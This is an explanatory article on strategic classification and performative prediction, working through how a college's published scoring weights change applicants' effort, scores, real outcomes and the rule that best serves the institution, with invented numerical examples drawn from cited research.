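# How publishing a decision rule changes applicants' predicted outcomes and admission chances

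## Published decision rules and applicants who respond to them

A scoring rule is a set of weights, one for each thing an applicant reports, that turns the report into a single number. Colleges, lenders and public agencies use such rules to choose between applicants, and some publish the weights, as Canada does with the points it gives to candidates for immigration. Applicants who read the weights can check how the institution judged them, and they also learn what to work on. If a college puts most of its weight on an admission test, applicants will spend their time on test preparation, but if it moves the weight to school grades, they will spend that time on coursework. In both cases, they prepare differently than they would have if the college had kept the weights secret.

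The response changes an applicant's score, as the applicant usually intends. It may also change how the applicant later does at college, if the extra work taught them something. Because the college admits by score, switching from one published rule to another changes who gets in, and some applicants lose a chance of admission they would have had under the old rule. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, proved an upper limit on the probability that this loss exceeds any given size. Their theorem assumes a particular model of how applicants behave, most of which comes from earlier work on decision rules and the people who respond to them.

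### The order of moves

Suppose a college scores applicants on two covariates (the features an applicant reports), an admission test and school grades. In the model of Vo and colleagues, one round of admissions runs as follows.

1. The college publishes its weights.
2. Applicants read the weights, decide how much effort to put into the test and into their grades, and report the results.
3. The college scores each report and admits or rejects the applicant.
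4. The people it admits enrol, and in time they earn college grades.

The college is the decision maker, and its weights are the published parameters, θ. It treats the score as a forecast of the student's college grade, so the score is also called the predicted outcome, ŷ. The grade the student actually earns is the real outcome, Y.

Economists call a game with this order a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game. The leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it and picks the best reply. In the textbook case, one firm sets its output before its rivals do. Economists solve the game by working backwards. They first work out how applicants would respond to each rule the college might publish, then find the rule that serves the college best given those responses.

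If a college and its applicants chose at the same time, the natural solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, pointed out that an institution can rely on such an equilibrium only while the other side knows nothing about the model the institution has committed to. A college that publishes its weights deliberately gives applicants this knowledge, so it can no longer rely on the equilibrium.

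Treating the institution as the leader, which moves first, also assumes that it revises its rule more slowly than applicants adapt. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a result in which an institution that revises its rule faster than people can adapt reaches a different equilibrium from one that revises slowly. In certain settings, both sides prefer the equilibrium that the fast institution reaches. College admission seems to be the slow case, since a college usually keeps its weights for at least a year and applicants have months to prepare. A lender that refits its model every week might fit the leader's role less well.

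### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of rules that classify people or things when those being classified can see the rule and then change their features, at some penalty. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer were among the first to model the problem as a leader-follower game. In their email example, a provider chooses a spam filter, and senders learn how it works and rewrite their messages. The penalty for rewriting a message grows with the squared distance between the old version and the new one. Brückner and Scheffer thought it too pessimistic to treat the sender as a pure enemy whose gain is always the provider's loss, as earlier work often had, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of the provider's goal of a well-run inbox.

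*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to admissions. Its opening example is the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. A school could use that number to predict who will do well, but only until parents learned of it and bought books they didn't read. In the formal game, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, may then change his features. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus a penalty for changing his features, so he changes them only if he can get accepted with a penalty below 2. Jury wants to give Contestant the correct label for his original features.

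Hardt and colleagues did not consider secrecy a robust answer to gaming, though they note that fear of manipulation is a common reason for keeping credit scores opaque. Details leak, outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces, and the law sometimes requires openness. They allowed that the analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in some cases. Their main results concern what Jury can compute. If the difficulty of obtaining a given set of features is the same from every starting point, Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule. Without this restriction, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

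That analysis assumes that Contestant's true class does not change. Buying books does not make the child a better pupil, so every response is gaming, meaning effort that raises the score without changing the real outcome. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) dropped this assumption in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*. Their example is car insurers, who often charge less to drivers who have completed a driving course. It may be that only careful people take the course, or the course may teach careful driving. If it does teach careful driving, the published discount leads to fewer accidents, the insurer's forecast stays accurate, and the insurer gains from having published its prices. Everything that follows about real outcomes depends on this possibility of improvement, meaning effort that raises the outcome itself.

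### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the broader problem of predictions that change what they are meant to predict, which they call performative. For example, when a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely, even though nobody has manipulated anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review with the same main title, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so prove false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

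Perdomo and colleagues' framework centers on the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population of covariates and outcomes that appears once the institution uses the rule θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this map is constant, so that the people in the training data and the people who later face the rule come from the same population. When the map varies, "the best rule" can mean two different things.

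A rule is stable if it predicts best on the very population it brought about. A college with a stable rule could publish its weights, wait for applicants to respond, refit the weights to the new data, and get the same weights back. A rule is optimal if no other rule has a smaller average error when one judges each rule on its own population. In symbols, where Risk(θ, D) is the average error of rule θ on population D:

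- θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)) over θ, with the population held fixed;
- θ_optimal minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ, with the population moving along with the rule.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber because the data that reach the institution never contradict the rule, even though a better one may exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) connects these ideas to the two kinds of game above by matching a stable rule to a Nash equilibrium and an optimal rule to a Stackelberg equilibrium. The institution anticipates applicants' responses only when it chooses the optimal rule.

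Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. A known feature X is either +1 or −1. The forecaster picks a weight θ and announces ½ + θX as the probability of heads. The coin then lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own influence and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The stable weight is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal weight, for squared error, is μ/(1 − 2ε).

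Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1. With the stable weight of 0.25, the forecaster announces a 75% chance of heads, and the coin falls heads 75% of the time. With the optimal weight of 0.333, the forecaster announces 83%, but the coin falls heads only 77% of the time. The average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the more extreme forecast has pushed the coin further from even odds and made it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". An institution that foresees how people will respond can likewise have good reason to prefer a rule whose predictions it knows to be wrong. The college in Vo and colleagues' model is in that position, although its goal is to improve the average real outcome of the students it admits rather than to reduce prediction error.

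Many institutions simply refit their rule whenever new data come in, without anticipating how applicants will respond. Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges quickly to a stable rule if the population responds weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain smoothness and convexity conditions. In a simulation that combined real credit records with an invented response by borrowers, refitting settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and never settled when it was very strong. Anagnostides and colleagues have since shown that once responses pass a certain threshold, finding even an approximately stable rule by any method is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

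Strategic classification is the special case in which the distribution map comes from people's own choices. Perdomo and colleagues construct the map D(θ) by taking each person in the population as it was before any rule, letting that person choose the features that maximise benefit minus cost under the rule θ, and pairing the new features with the old outcome. The optimal rule for this map is the Stackelberg equilibrium of the game between institution and applicants. Not every distribution map comes from strategic choices. For example, the bank's self-fulfilling interest rate has a distribution map, but its borrowers don't choose their features to influence the bank's decision.

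Strategic classification is arguably the most common mechanism of performative prediction. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a field with many theorems but little data. They know of no work that has measured a distribution map by deploying one rule after another on real people. Each deployment shows the response to only one rule, borrowers may take years to rearrange their finances, and experiments with people's loans can be costly or unethical. Researchers therefore mostly take a real dataset and add an assumed response to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues also object that people in most settings see only decisions, not the exact weights, so a model in which they react to the weights θ is not wholly realistic. This objection is weakest where an institution publishes its weights.

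### The linear model

Calculating how much an applicant's score or chances change requires a specific model of how applicants respond to the published rule. Shavit and colleagues provided a linear model. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) adapted it to university admissions in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, and Vo and colleagues added the step where the college admits some applicants and rejects the rest. The version for a single college uses these symbols.

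| Symbol | Name | In the college example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | baseline | the test score and grades an applicant would have without any effort made in response to the rule |
| a | effort | how much the applicant puts into test preparation and into coursework |
| E | effort conversion matrix | how much one unit of each kind of effort raises the test score and the grades |
| X = B + Ea | covariates | the test score and grades the applicant finally reports |
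| θ | published parameters | the weights the college has announced |
| ŷ = X·θ | predicted outcome | the applicant's score |
| θ* | causal parameters | the true effect of test score and grades on the college grade |
| O | noise | everything else that affects the college grade |
| Y = X·θ* + O | real outcome | the college grade |
| γ | responsiveness | how much the applicant values a higher score relative to the cost of effort |

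The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so X·θ is test score times test weight plus grades times grade weight. One activity can change several covariates. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an insurance customer who buys a new car, which raises both the car's safety rating and its repair cost. The noise O need not be independent of the baseline. Harris and colleagues give the example of a student's background, which can lower both school and college results. A college therefore cannot generally recover θ* from an ordinary regression of college grades on test scores and school grades.

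The applicant chooses effort to maximise the utility

u(a) = γŷ − ½‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared efforts. Squaring makes each further unit of effort cost more than the last. Substituting X = B + Ea into the score splits it into a part that effort cannot touch and a part that it can:

u(a) = γB·θ + γa·(Eᵀθ) − ½‖a‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives γEᵀθ − a = 0, and therefore

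a = γEᵀθ.

The applicant's best response is to work at each activity in proportion to the points that one unit of that effort adds to the score. Each entry of Eᵀθ gives these points for one activity.

The answer does not depend on the baseline B. Two applicants with the same E and γ make the same effort wherever they start, and both applicants' covariates rise by γEEᵀθ. Publishing a rule thus shifts the whole distribution of applicants in one direction without changing its shape. (Kehrenberg and colleagues list linear scores with quadratic costs as an instance of a location family.) Hardt and colleagues' Contestant, by contrast, makes no effort unless it would get him past the threshold.

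Which picture is closer to real applicants depends on what they want. Vo and colleagues say that applicants want the best chance of admission, but their utility function counts the score itself. As long as a higher score means a higher chance, both goals favor raising the score. But for admission, a few extra points matter a great deal to someone near the cutoff and hardly at all to someone far above it. The linear model leaves out that difference, but it lets one calculate an applicant's response in a line.

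### A college with two covariates

The following numbers are invented for illustration and describe no actual college. Order the entries as test first, grades second, and measure both covariates in standard deviations of the baseline, so that the baseline standard deviation is 1 and an applicant with a baseline of (0, 0) is average on both. Then let

θ* = (0.4, 0.9), E = diag(2, 1), γ = 0.25.

Under these causal parameters, raising the test score by one standard deviation raises the later college grade by 0.4 points, and raising school grades by one standard deviation raises it by 0.9. Working to raise the test score therefore improves college grades, but less than an equal gain in school grades does. In their simulations, Vo and colleagues followed Harris and colleagues in centring the causal parameters on (0, 0.5), so the test had no effect on college grades on average.

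The matrix diag(2, 1) has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so one unit of test preparation raises the test score by two standard deviations, one unit of coursework raises grades by one, and neither activity affects the other covariate. A responsiveness of 0.25 means that an extra point of predicted outcome is worth a quarter of a unit of cost to the applicant. The first full unit of any one kind of effort has a cost of ½, so it would have to raise the predicted outcome by two points to offset that cost.

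Suppose the college can publish either of two rules. The causal rule uses the true effects, θ* = (0.4, 0.9), as its weights. The other rule uses the decision maker's optimal parameters, θAO = (0.872, 0.490), which under Vo and colleagues' conditions maximise the average real outcome of the students the college admits. The two sets of weights have almost the same length (0.985 and 1) and differ mainly in that the causal rule gives more weight to grades than to the test, while the other does the reverse.

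Under the causal rule, a unit of test preparation adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points to the score, and a unit of coursework adds 0.9. Multiplying these gains by γ gives efforts of 0.2 and 0.225. The same calculation for the rival rule gives the rest of the table.

| Published rule | Effort on test | Effort on grades | Rise in test score | Rise in grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ* = (0.4, 0.9) | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.400 | 0.225 |
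| θAO = (0.872, 0.490) | 0.436 | 0.123 | 0.872 | 0.123 |

The causal rule gives grades more than twice the weight of the test, but applicants split their effort almost evenly between them because test scores are much easier to raise. The rival rule gives more weight to the test, which is also easier to improve, so applicants put more than twice as much effort into it as under the causal rule and cut their effort on grades by almost half. Their total effort, measured as ½‖a‖², rises from 0.045 to 0.103.

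## How applicants' effort changes their real outcomes

The college chooses the weights in the score but not the causal parameters θ*, so the same effort can raise an applicant's score a lot while barely raising their later college grade.

### Two gains from the same effort

Under the best response, every applicant's covariates rise by γEEᵀθ. Weighting that rise by the published parameters gives the gain in score, and weighting it by the causal parameters gives the gain in real outcome:

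- gain in score = γθᵀEEᵀθ;
- gain in real outcome = γθᵀEEᵀθ*.

The baseline B and the noise O drop out because effort changes neither. The gain in score is γ times the squared length of Eᵀθ, so it is never negative. The change in real outcome can be positive or negative, depending on whether the activities that raise the score also raise the outcome.

In the college example, γ is 0.25 and EEᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The first two rows below use the original causal parameters. The third is a variant in which the test has no effect on college grades but the college admits on the test alone.

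| Published rule | Causal parameters | Gain in score | Gain in college grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ* = (0.4, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.3625 | 0.3625 |
| θAO = (0.872, 0.490) | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.820 | 0.459 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 |

When the college publishes the causal parameters, scores and college grades rise equally by construction. When it publishes θAO, college grades rise by more, although the weights do not accurately reflect what matters for college work. Applicants put in twice as much effort per unit of weight on the test as per unit of weight on grades (0.5 against 0.25), and the two kinds of effort are almost equally useful, adding 0.8 and 0.9 to the college grade per unit. Weight on the test therefore raises college grades more than the same weight on grades does. However, the forecast is worse under θAO because scores rise by 0.361 more than college grades do.

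In the variant, each applicant puts half a unit of effort into the test, at a cost of 0.125. This raises their test score by one standard deviation but doesn't improve their college grades. If the college had published (0, 1) instead, applicants would have put a quarter of a unit into coursework and raised their college grades by 0.125.

### Gaming and improvement

In the linear model, effort a changes an applicant's score by θ·Ea and their real outcome by θ*·Ea. Effort is improvement if it raises the real outcome, and gaming if it raises the score but leaves the real outcome unchanged or lowers it.

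*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines incentives for improvement and gaming without assuming linearity. I(f) is the average outcome after people respond to a rule f, minus the average outcome the same people would have had without responding. The rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. For the college, I(f) is γθᵀEEᵀθ*. Because the definition classifies rules by their average effect, a rule still counts as incentivising improvement when most people game and a few improve. The paper also defines the same quantity for people with a given set of features, which reveals such cases.

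Test coaching is harder to classify. The two-covariate model predicts 0.4 more grade points for every test point, whether the applicant earned it by learning algebra or by learning when to guess. Suppose that the college grade depends on subject knowledge, which the college can't see, with a weight of 0.8, and that the test score itself has no effect. (These numbers are invented too.) A unit of effort on guessing tricks adds 2 to the test score and nothing to knowledge. A unit of study adds 1 to each. A coaching course that does some of both adds 2 to the score and 0.5 to knowledge. The course raises the college grade by 0.4, so it is improvement by either definition, but each test point gained through it raises the grade only a quarter as much as a test point gained by study. Teachers' methods of test preparation vary in a similar way. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*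 (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds. Advocates of high-stakes testing want three of them: working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. Cheating is at the other end of the list, and reallocation, alignment and coaching are in between.

A covariate can also cause one outcome but not another. Vo and colleagues let each decision maker have its own causal parameters, and they illustrate this with a statistics department and a cyber-security department. Suppose that one department's parameters are (0.4, 0.9) and the other's are (0, 0.5), and that both publish the same rule (1, 0) to applicants with a combined responsiveness of 0.25. An extra point on the test raises later grades by 0.4 in the first department but does not change them in the second. Whether preparation counts as improvement or gaming therefore depends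 on the outcome being considered, and here it is improvement for the first department and gaming for the second.

A rule that uses causal covariates doesn't always improve applicants' real outcomes, and a rule that uses none sometimes does. Miller and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the rule uses only Z. People can change X and Z, and changing them together takes less effort than changing Z alone. If the effort required for each change is set suitably, they raise Z by 1 and X by 0.5, and Y rises by 0.5 even though Z has no effect on it. Ordinary exams arguably work this way. Getting a better mark doesn't itself improve a pupil's understanding of chemistry, but for most pupils the easiest way to get one is to understand more chemistry.

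Rewarding a true cause of a good outcome can also make the outcome worse, as in Shavit and colleagues' example of a car insurer. Holding a motorcycle licence makes a customer one point safer, because riders understand how other riders behave. But learning to ride also makes the customer more of a thrill-seeker, which lowers their defensive driving, which the insurer can't observe, by two points. A discount for the licence therefore makes customers less safe overall. A discount for owning a car makes them safer, even though ownership itself has no effect on accidents, because people who have just bought a car drive carefully to protect it.

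The definitions also reflect the institution's point of view, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare risk tool that counts a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps, toward its risk score. Families might avoid help they need to keep their score down. That would make them worse off, which matters more than whether it is called gaming.

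### What the institution has to know

Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that reward improvement can also discover causes. Their argument uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Ordinary data can show which variables are linked but not, in general, which way the arrows point. Now imagine a procedure that takes data and the costs of changing each feature, and returns either a rule that raises the average outcome or the answer that none exists. To find the direction of the link between A and B:

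1. Treat B as the outcome.
2. Set the costs so that A is the only feature people can afford to change.
3. Run the procedure. If A causes B, some rule gets people to change A in a way that raises B, and the procedure must return one. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, and the procedure must report failure.

One run per link gives the direction of every arrow. The proof assumes that for each cause there is some change to it that raises its effect on average. (This can fail. If Y equals X times an independent random number with mean zero, the two are linked, but no choice of X raises the average of Y.)

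The theorem is about a procedure that solves every such problem, but a college has to solve only one, which can be easy in the linear model. Half of all possible weightings raise real outcomes, since if θ lowers them then −θ raises them. In the original college example, any non-negative weights raise real outcomes unless both are zero. A college could pick such weights without estimating anything, as long as it believed that test preparation and coursework both do some good. That belief is causal knowledge, though it is easy to obtain. The college would need to know much more to find the weights that raise outcomes the most. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not hardness results, and conclude only that designing incentives without causal reasoning is unlikely to work.

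Shavit and colleagues showed how to get that knowledge by experiment. The gain in real outcome is the dot product of the published weights θ and a fixed vector γEEᵀθ*, so the best rule of length 1 points in the direction of that vector. The institution can measure the vector one entry at a time. It first publishes no weights and records the average outcome as a baseline. It then publishes one rule for each covariate in turn, with all the weight on that covariate, and records how far the average outcome rises above the baseline.

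In the college example this takes three groups of applicants. Test-only weights raise college grades by 0.4 and grades-only weights raise them by 0.225. Scaled to length 1, (0.4, 0.225) is (0.872, 0.490), which is θAO. The college never learns θ*, E or γ separately and doesn't need to. (The rule that is best for all applicants need not be best for those admitted. The numbers in the example make the two coincide.)

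With d covariates, the method takes d + 1 rounds. The theorem guarantees that on the order of λd/ε applicants per round are enough to come within ε of the best achievable average outcome with high probability, where λ bounds how widely the baseline covariates spread. It assumes that the noise in outcomes has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. In the college example, if the two baselines are uncorrelated, an error of 0.05 grade points requires about 4,000 applicants per round, or 12,000 over the three rounds. This calculation uses the constant of 100 from Shavit and colleagues' algorithm.

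No round depends on the results of another, so the institution can run them all at once on separate groups. Still, the method suits a lender better than a college. Each round needs new people, and predictions are worse during the experiment. Shavit and colleagues recommend the method where outcomes arrive soon after decisions, as with short-term credit. The method also needs outcomes for everyone in a round, and a college sees later grades only for the students it admits.

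By their own formula, even when the institution observes every causal feature, publishing the causal parameters θ* gives the best outcomes only if γEEᵀθ* points in the same direction as θ*. They are therefore wrong to say that, in this case, publishing θ* always gives the best outcomes along with the best predictions and estimates. In the college example the directions differ, and θ*, scaled to length 1, raises grades by 0.368, compared with 0.459 for θAO.

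### Which kinds of effort a rule can induce

An institution may care how people raise their covariates as well as how much. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when a rule can get people to divide their effort the way the institution wants, if the institution sees only the covariates that effort produces. In their example, a teacher grades a class on a test and homework. Students have a fixed amount of effort. Each unit spent studying adds 2 to both marks, each unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and each unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark.

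The teacher can get students to only study, even though cheating and copying are each the fastest way to raise one mark. Matching one unit of study would take more effort in total, two thirds of a unit of cheating plus two thirds of a unit of copying. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. Outside that range, the student cheats or copies. If a unit of study added only 1 to each mark, a third of a unit of cheating plus a third of a unit of copying would replace it, and no grading scheme that rewards better marks could make students study.

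The general theorem is that if some rule that never penalises better features can induce a given division of effort, a linear rule can too. Whether such a rule exists depends only on which activities receive effort, not on how much each receives or how fast returns diminish. A college can therefore restrict itself to a published set of weights without reducing the range of effort divisions it can induce. Finding the weights for a specified division is computationally easy, but finding the best division can be NP-hard when the college would accept many different activities.

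These conclusions depend on how the model defines the cost of effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan's students have a fixed amount of effort, so they put all of it into whatever raises their score most. In the college model, where costs are squared, people put some effort into everything that raises their score. If the same students had squared costs and a responsiveness of 0.25, and each mark counted for half, they would put 0.5 units into studying, 0.375 into cheating and 0.375 into copying. No pair of positive weights would stop the cheating. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a broader family of costs, and to people who want to pass with reasonable probability rather than score as high as possible. It also covers people who don't fully know the rule or what causes what.

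Facing several rounds can also encourage applicants to improve. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that, in a single round, a rule can lead applicants to improve only if some way of improving yields more per unit of effort than every way of gaming. Over several rounds, applicants also count the later benefits of the skills they keep. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that this multiplies the effective effort of improving by one minus the product of two numbers, the weight people give to the future and the share of a skill they retain. Suppose improving takes twice as much effort as gaming, and the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.8. The effective effort of improving is then 0.28 × 2 = 0.56 of the effort of gaming, so a well-designed sequence of rules could lead applicants to improve where a single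 rule would fail.

### Two shifts in the data

An institution that wants accurate forecasts has a different problem, because even a good outcome is a forecasting error if the institution didn't predict it. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, pointed out that earlier work had conflated the fact that outcomes can change with the goal of improving them. They distinguished the change in people's features from a possible change in how those features relate to outcomes.

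If the rule uses only features that correlate with the outcome without causing it, both shifts occur. In the variant college, suppose that well-supported pupils do better both on the test and at college, so the test predicts college grades without affecting them. After the college publishes (1, 0), an applicant who reports a test score of 1.0 would otherwise have scored 0, and will earn the college grades that a score of 0 used to predict. In the linear model, the college can correct for this by subtracting the increase in test scores, which is the same for everyone. Horowitz and Rosenfeld study accept-or-reject decisions, where people change their features just enough to be accepted. Applicants from different starting points then report identical features, and collecting more data does not make it possible to distinguish them.

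If the rule uses only causal features, and the unobserved causes are independent of them, only the first shift occurs. More applicants have high grades, but a given grade predicts the same outcome as before. In the college model, the unobserved causes may not be independent of the features. An applicant who raises their grade through extra coursework still has the background of someone who started with a lower grade, so the college may expect too much of them even though the coursework helped.

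### When the institution's self-interest guides applicants well

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, found conditions under which an institution that cares only about its own results will still encourage improvement. In their model, each person has a single score and is either qualified or not. They can do nothing, manipulate the score, or improve, which takes more effort but tends to raise the score further and makes them qualified. People just below the threshold manipulate, because a small boost will probably be enough. If improvement doesn't take too much effort, people further below it improve.

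A firm that anticipates all this sets a higher threshold than one that ignores it, so that manipulation no longer gets unqualified people in. Fewer of them manipulate and more improve. Some qualified people who would have passed without doing anything now have to manipulate or improve to get in. The proof requires many conditions on how scores and boosts are distributed. If improvement takes too much effort, nobody improves at any threshold. The college model omits this effect because its applicants respond to the weights but not to the cutoff.

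Raising the threshold can also increase manipulation. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models improvement that can fail and an institution that catches some manipulators. If the probability that improvement succeeds and the probability of catching a manipulator add up to at least one, unqualified people become more likely to manipulate as the threshold rises. The two models define manipulation differently. In Xie and colleagues' model, a manipulator presents the features of a qualified person, for example by hiring someone to sit the exam, so a high threshold stops manipulators no more often than it stops qualified people. In the model, everyone must also either manipulate or improve. Raising standards thus seems a good response to minor polishing but a poor one to impersonation. Xie and colleagues suggest that the institution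 instead change how much weight its objective gives to successful improvement, failed improvement and manipulation. This can reduce manipulation, but the institution is then no longer simply maximising its own utility.

The choice of features also matters. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, consider a lender that uses only causal features and sets a deliberately strict standard. People it would wrongly have rejected then improve until they are safely creditworthy. The lender's errors fall to zero if unobserved factors decide the outcome only within a limited range of the features and everyone in that range is able to move out of it. The second condition would be hard for poor applicants to meet. Borrowers may gain too, because someone who gets a loan by gaming the rule may later default.

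All of this assumes that the institution knows how outcomes respond. If it doesn't, it can treat every response as gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule makes no more errors than one that ignores responses, even when people really do improve. With a single feature, the threshold that correctly accounts for improvement lies between the thresholds of these two rules. On a dataset of American incomes, with simulated responses, a standard classifier led 4,091 people to change their features, of whom 1,330 improved. A classifier trained to allow for improvement led 2,640 to change, of whom 2,310 improved, and its error rate was 6.4%, compared with 40.6% for the standard classifier.

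These figures depend on Shrivastava and colleagues' assumption that anyone who acquires a set of features also acquires the success rate of the people who had those features before. Under this assumption, parents who buy books to impress a school would raise their child's chances of success. This removes most of the difficulty of estimating real outcomes, but the result is reliable only where the features cause success.

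Fairness constraints can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh study two such constraints. One requires a firm to accept equal shares of two groups, and the other requires it to accept equal shares of the qualified people in each. The firm usually complies by lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the other. More unqualified people in the disadvantaged group can then get in by manipulating, and fewer people in that group improve. More people improve in the advantaged group.

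In simulations based on American credit scores, with assumed costs and boosts, both constraints reduced improvement among Black applicants when the firm ignored how applicants would respond. When the firm anticipated their responses, it lowered the threshold only slightly to equalise acceptance rates, because it expected more applicants to become qualified. Qualification rates among both Black and white applicants were then higher than when the firm ignored their responses.

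## Why the rule that serves the decision maker differs from the causal one

The gains in college grades worked out so far were averages over all applicants, but a college teaches only the students it admits. Vo and colleagues assume that it wants to raise those students' average grade. Its published weights affect that average by determining who gets in and what applicants work on beforehand. The weights that pick the best students usually differ from the weights that raise applicants' grades the most, and the causal parameters θ* may not be best for either purpose.

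### Base performance and improvement

Take a single college, and suppose that everyone it admits enrols. Substituting X = B + Ea into the real outcome splits the average into two parts:

average real outcome = average of (B·θ* + O) + average of (Ea)·θ*,

where both averages cover admitted students only. The first part is base performance, the college grades these students would have earned without any effort made in response to the rule. The second is improvement, the grades that their effort added.

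A rule can change base performance only by changing who gets in. In a model without selection, base performance is therefore constant, and the institution needs to consider only improvement. If all applicants share the same E and γ, improvement is γθᵀEEᵀθ* for both admitted and rejected applicants.

### The optimal weights

Vo and colleagues find the best weights under three assumptions:

- All applicants have the same effort conversion matrix E and the same responsiveness γ.
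- Base performance is linear in the weights, so it equals α·θ + β for some fixed vector α and constant β.
- The weights have length at most 1. (Without a limit, a college could double its weights, double everyone's effort, and go on raising grades forever.)

The average real outcome of the admitted is then (α + γEEᵀθ*)·θ + β. This is largest when θ has length 1 and points in the direction of α + γEEᵀθ*, which gives their Theorem 3.1:

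θAO = (α + γEEᵀθ*) / ‖α + γEEᵀθ*‖.

Each entry of α is how much base performance rises when the college puts one more unit of weight on the corresponding covariate and so admits different people. It reflects unobserved factors as well as the covariates. If applicants with high test scores also tend to have supportive families, putting weight on the test admits more students with supportive families, and α includes the benefit of that support even if the test itself has no effect on college grades.

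A special case shows where α comes from. Suppose the college admits a fixed share of applicants by rank, the baselines are independent with standard deviation 1, and baselines and noise are jointly normal. For weights of length 1, we then get α by adding the covariance of each baseline with the noise to θ* and multiplying the sum by a number that grows as the college becomes more selective. The number is 0.798 if the college admits the top half and 2.063 if it admits the top 5%.

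If the noise is unrelated to the baselines, α points in the same direction as θ*, so the causal parameters are the best weights for choosing students. They are still not the best weights overall, because EEᵀθ* gives more weight to whatever is easier to improve. For the college example, where θ* = (0.4, 0.9) and γEEᵀθ* = (0.4, 0.225), the formula gives the following:

| Share admitted | Optimal weights | Average improvement |
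| --- | --- | --- |
| everyone | (0.872, 0.490) | 0.459 |
| top half | (0.606, 0.795) | 0.421 |
| top 5% | (0.507, 0.862) | 0.397 |

The causal parameters θ*, scaled to length 1, are (0.406, 0.914). A very selective college publishes a rule close to θ* because choosing the right students matters more to it than motivating them.

A college thus has two reasons to depart from θ*. Some covariates are easier to improve than others, and some reveal unobserved qualities that they don't cause. The college would publish weights in the direction of θ* only if neither reason applied or the two cancelled out.

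### When selection and improvement align

By Corollary 3.2 in Vo and colleagues, the college's optimal weights also produce the greatest possible improvement if α = (k − γ)EEᵀθ* for some positive k. The numerator of θAO is then kEEᵀθ*, and k drops out when the vector is scaled to length 1. In the college example, the resulting weights are again (0.872, 0.490).

If k is greater than γ, the vectors α and EEᵀθ* point the same way, so the same weights select the best students and motivate applicants most. If k is less than γ, the vectors point in opposite directions. The college still publishes (0.872, 0.490) because the incentive is the stronger effect, but of all the permitted rules, this one selects the students with the lowest base performance. The corollary guarantees the most improvement, but it guarantees the best selection only when k is at least γ.

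Exact alignment would be a coincidence, because how easily applicants can raise a test score has no obvious connection with what a high baseline score indicates about them. A college also can't do much to bring it about. In the special case above, admitting more or fewer applicants changes the length of α but not its direction, which depends on the applicants.

Now suppose α = (−0.6, 0.3). Putting more weight on the test then admits students with lower base performance, perhaps because many top scorers come from schools that drill pupils for the test and teach little else. Adding γEEᵀθ* = (0.4, 0.225) gives (−0.2, 0.525), and scaling to length 1 gives θAO = (−0.356, 0.934). The table leaves out the constant β, which is the same for every rule.

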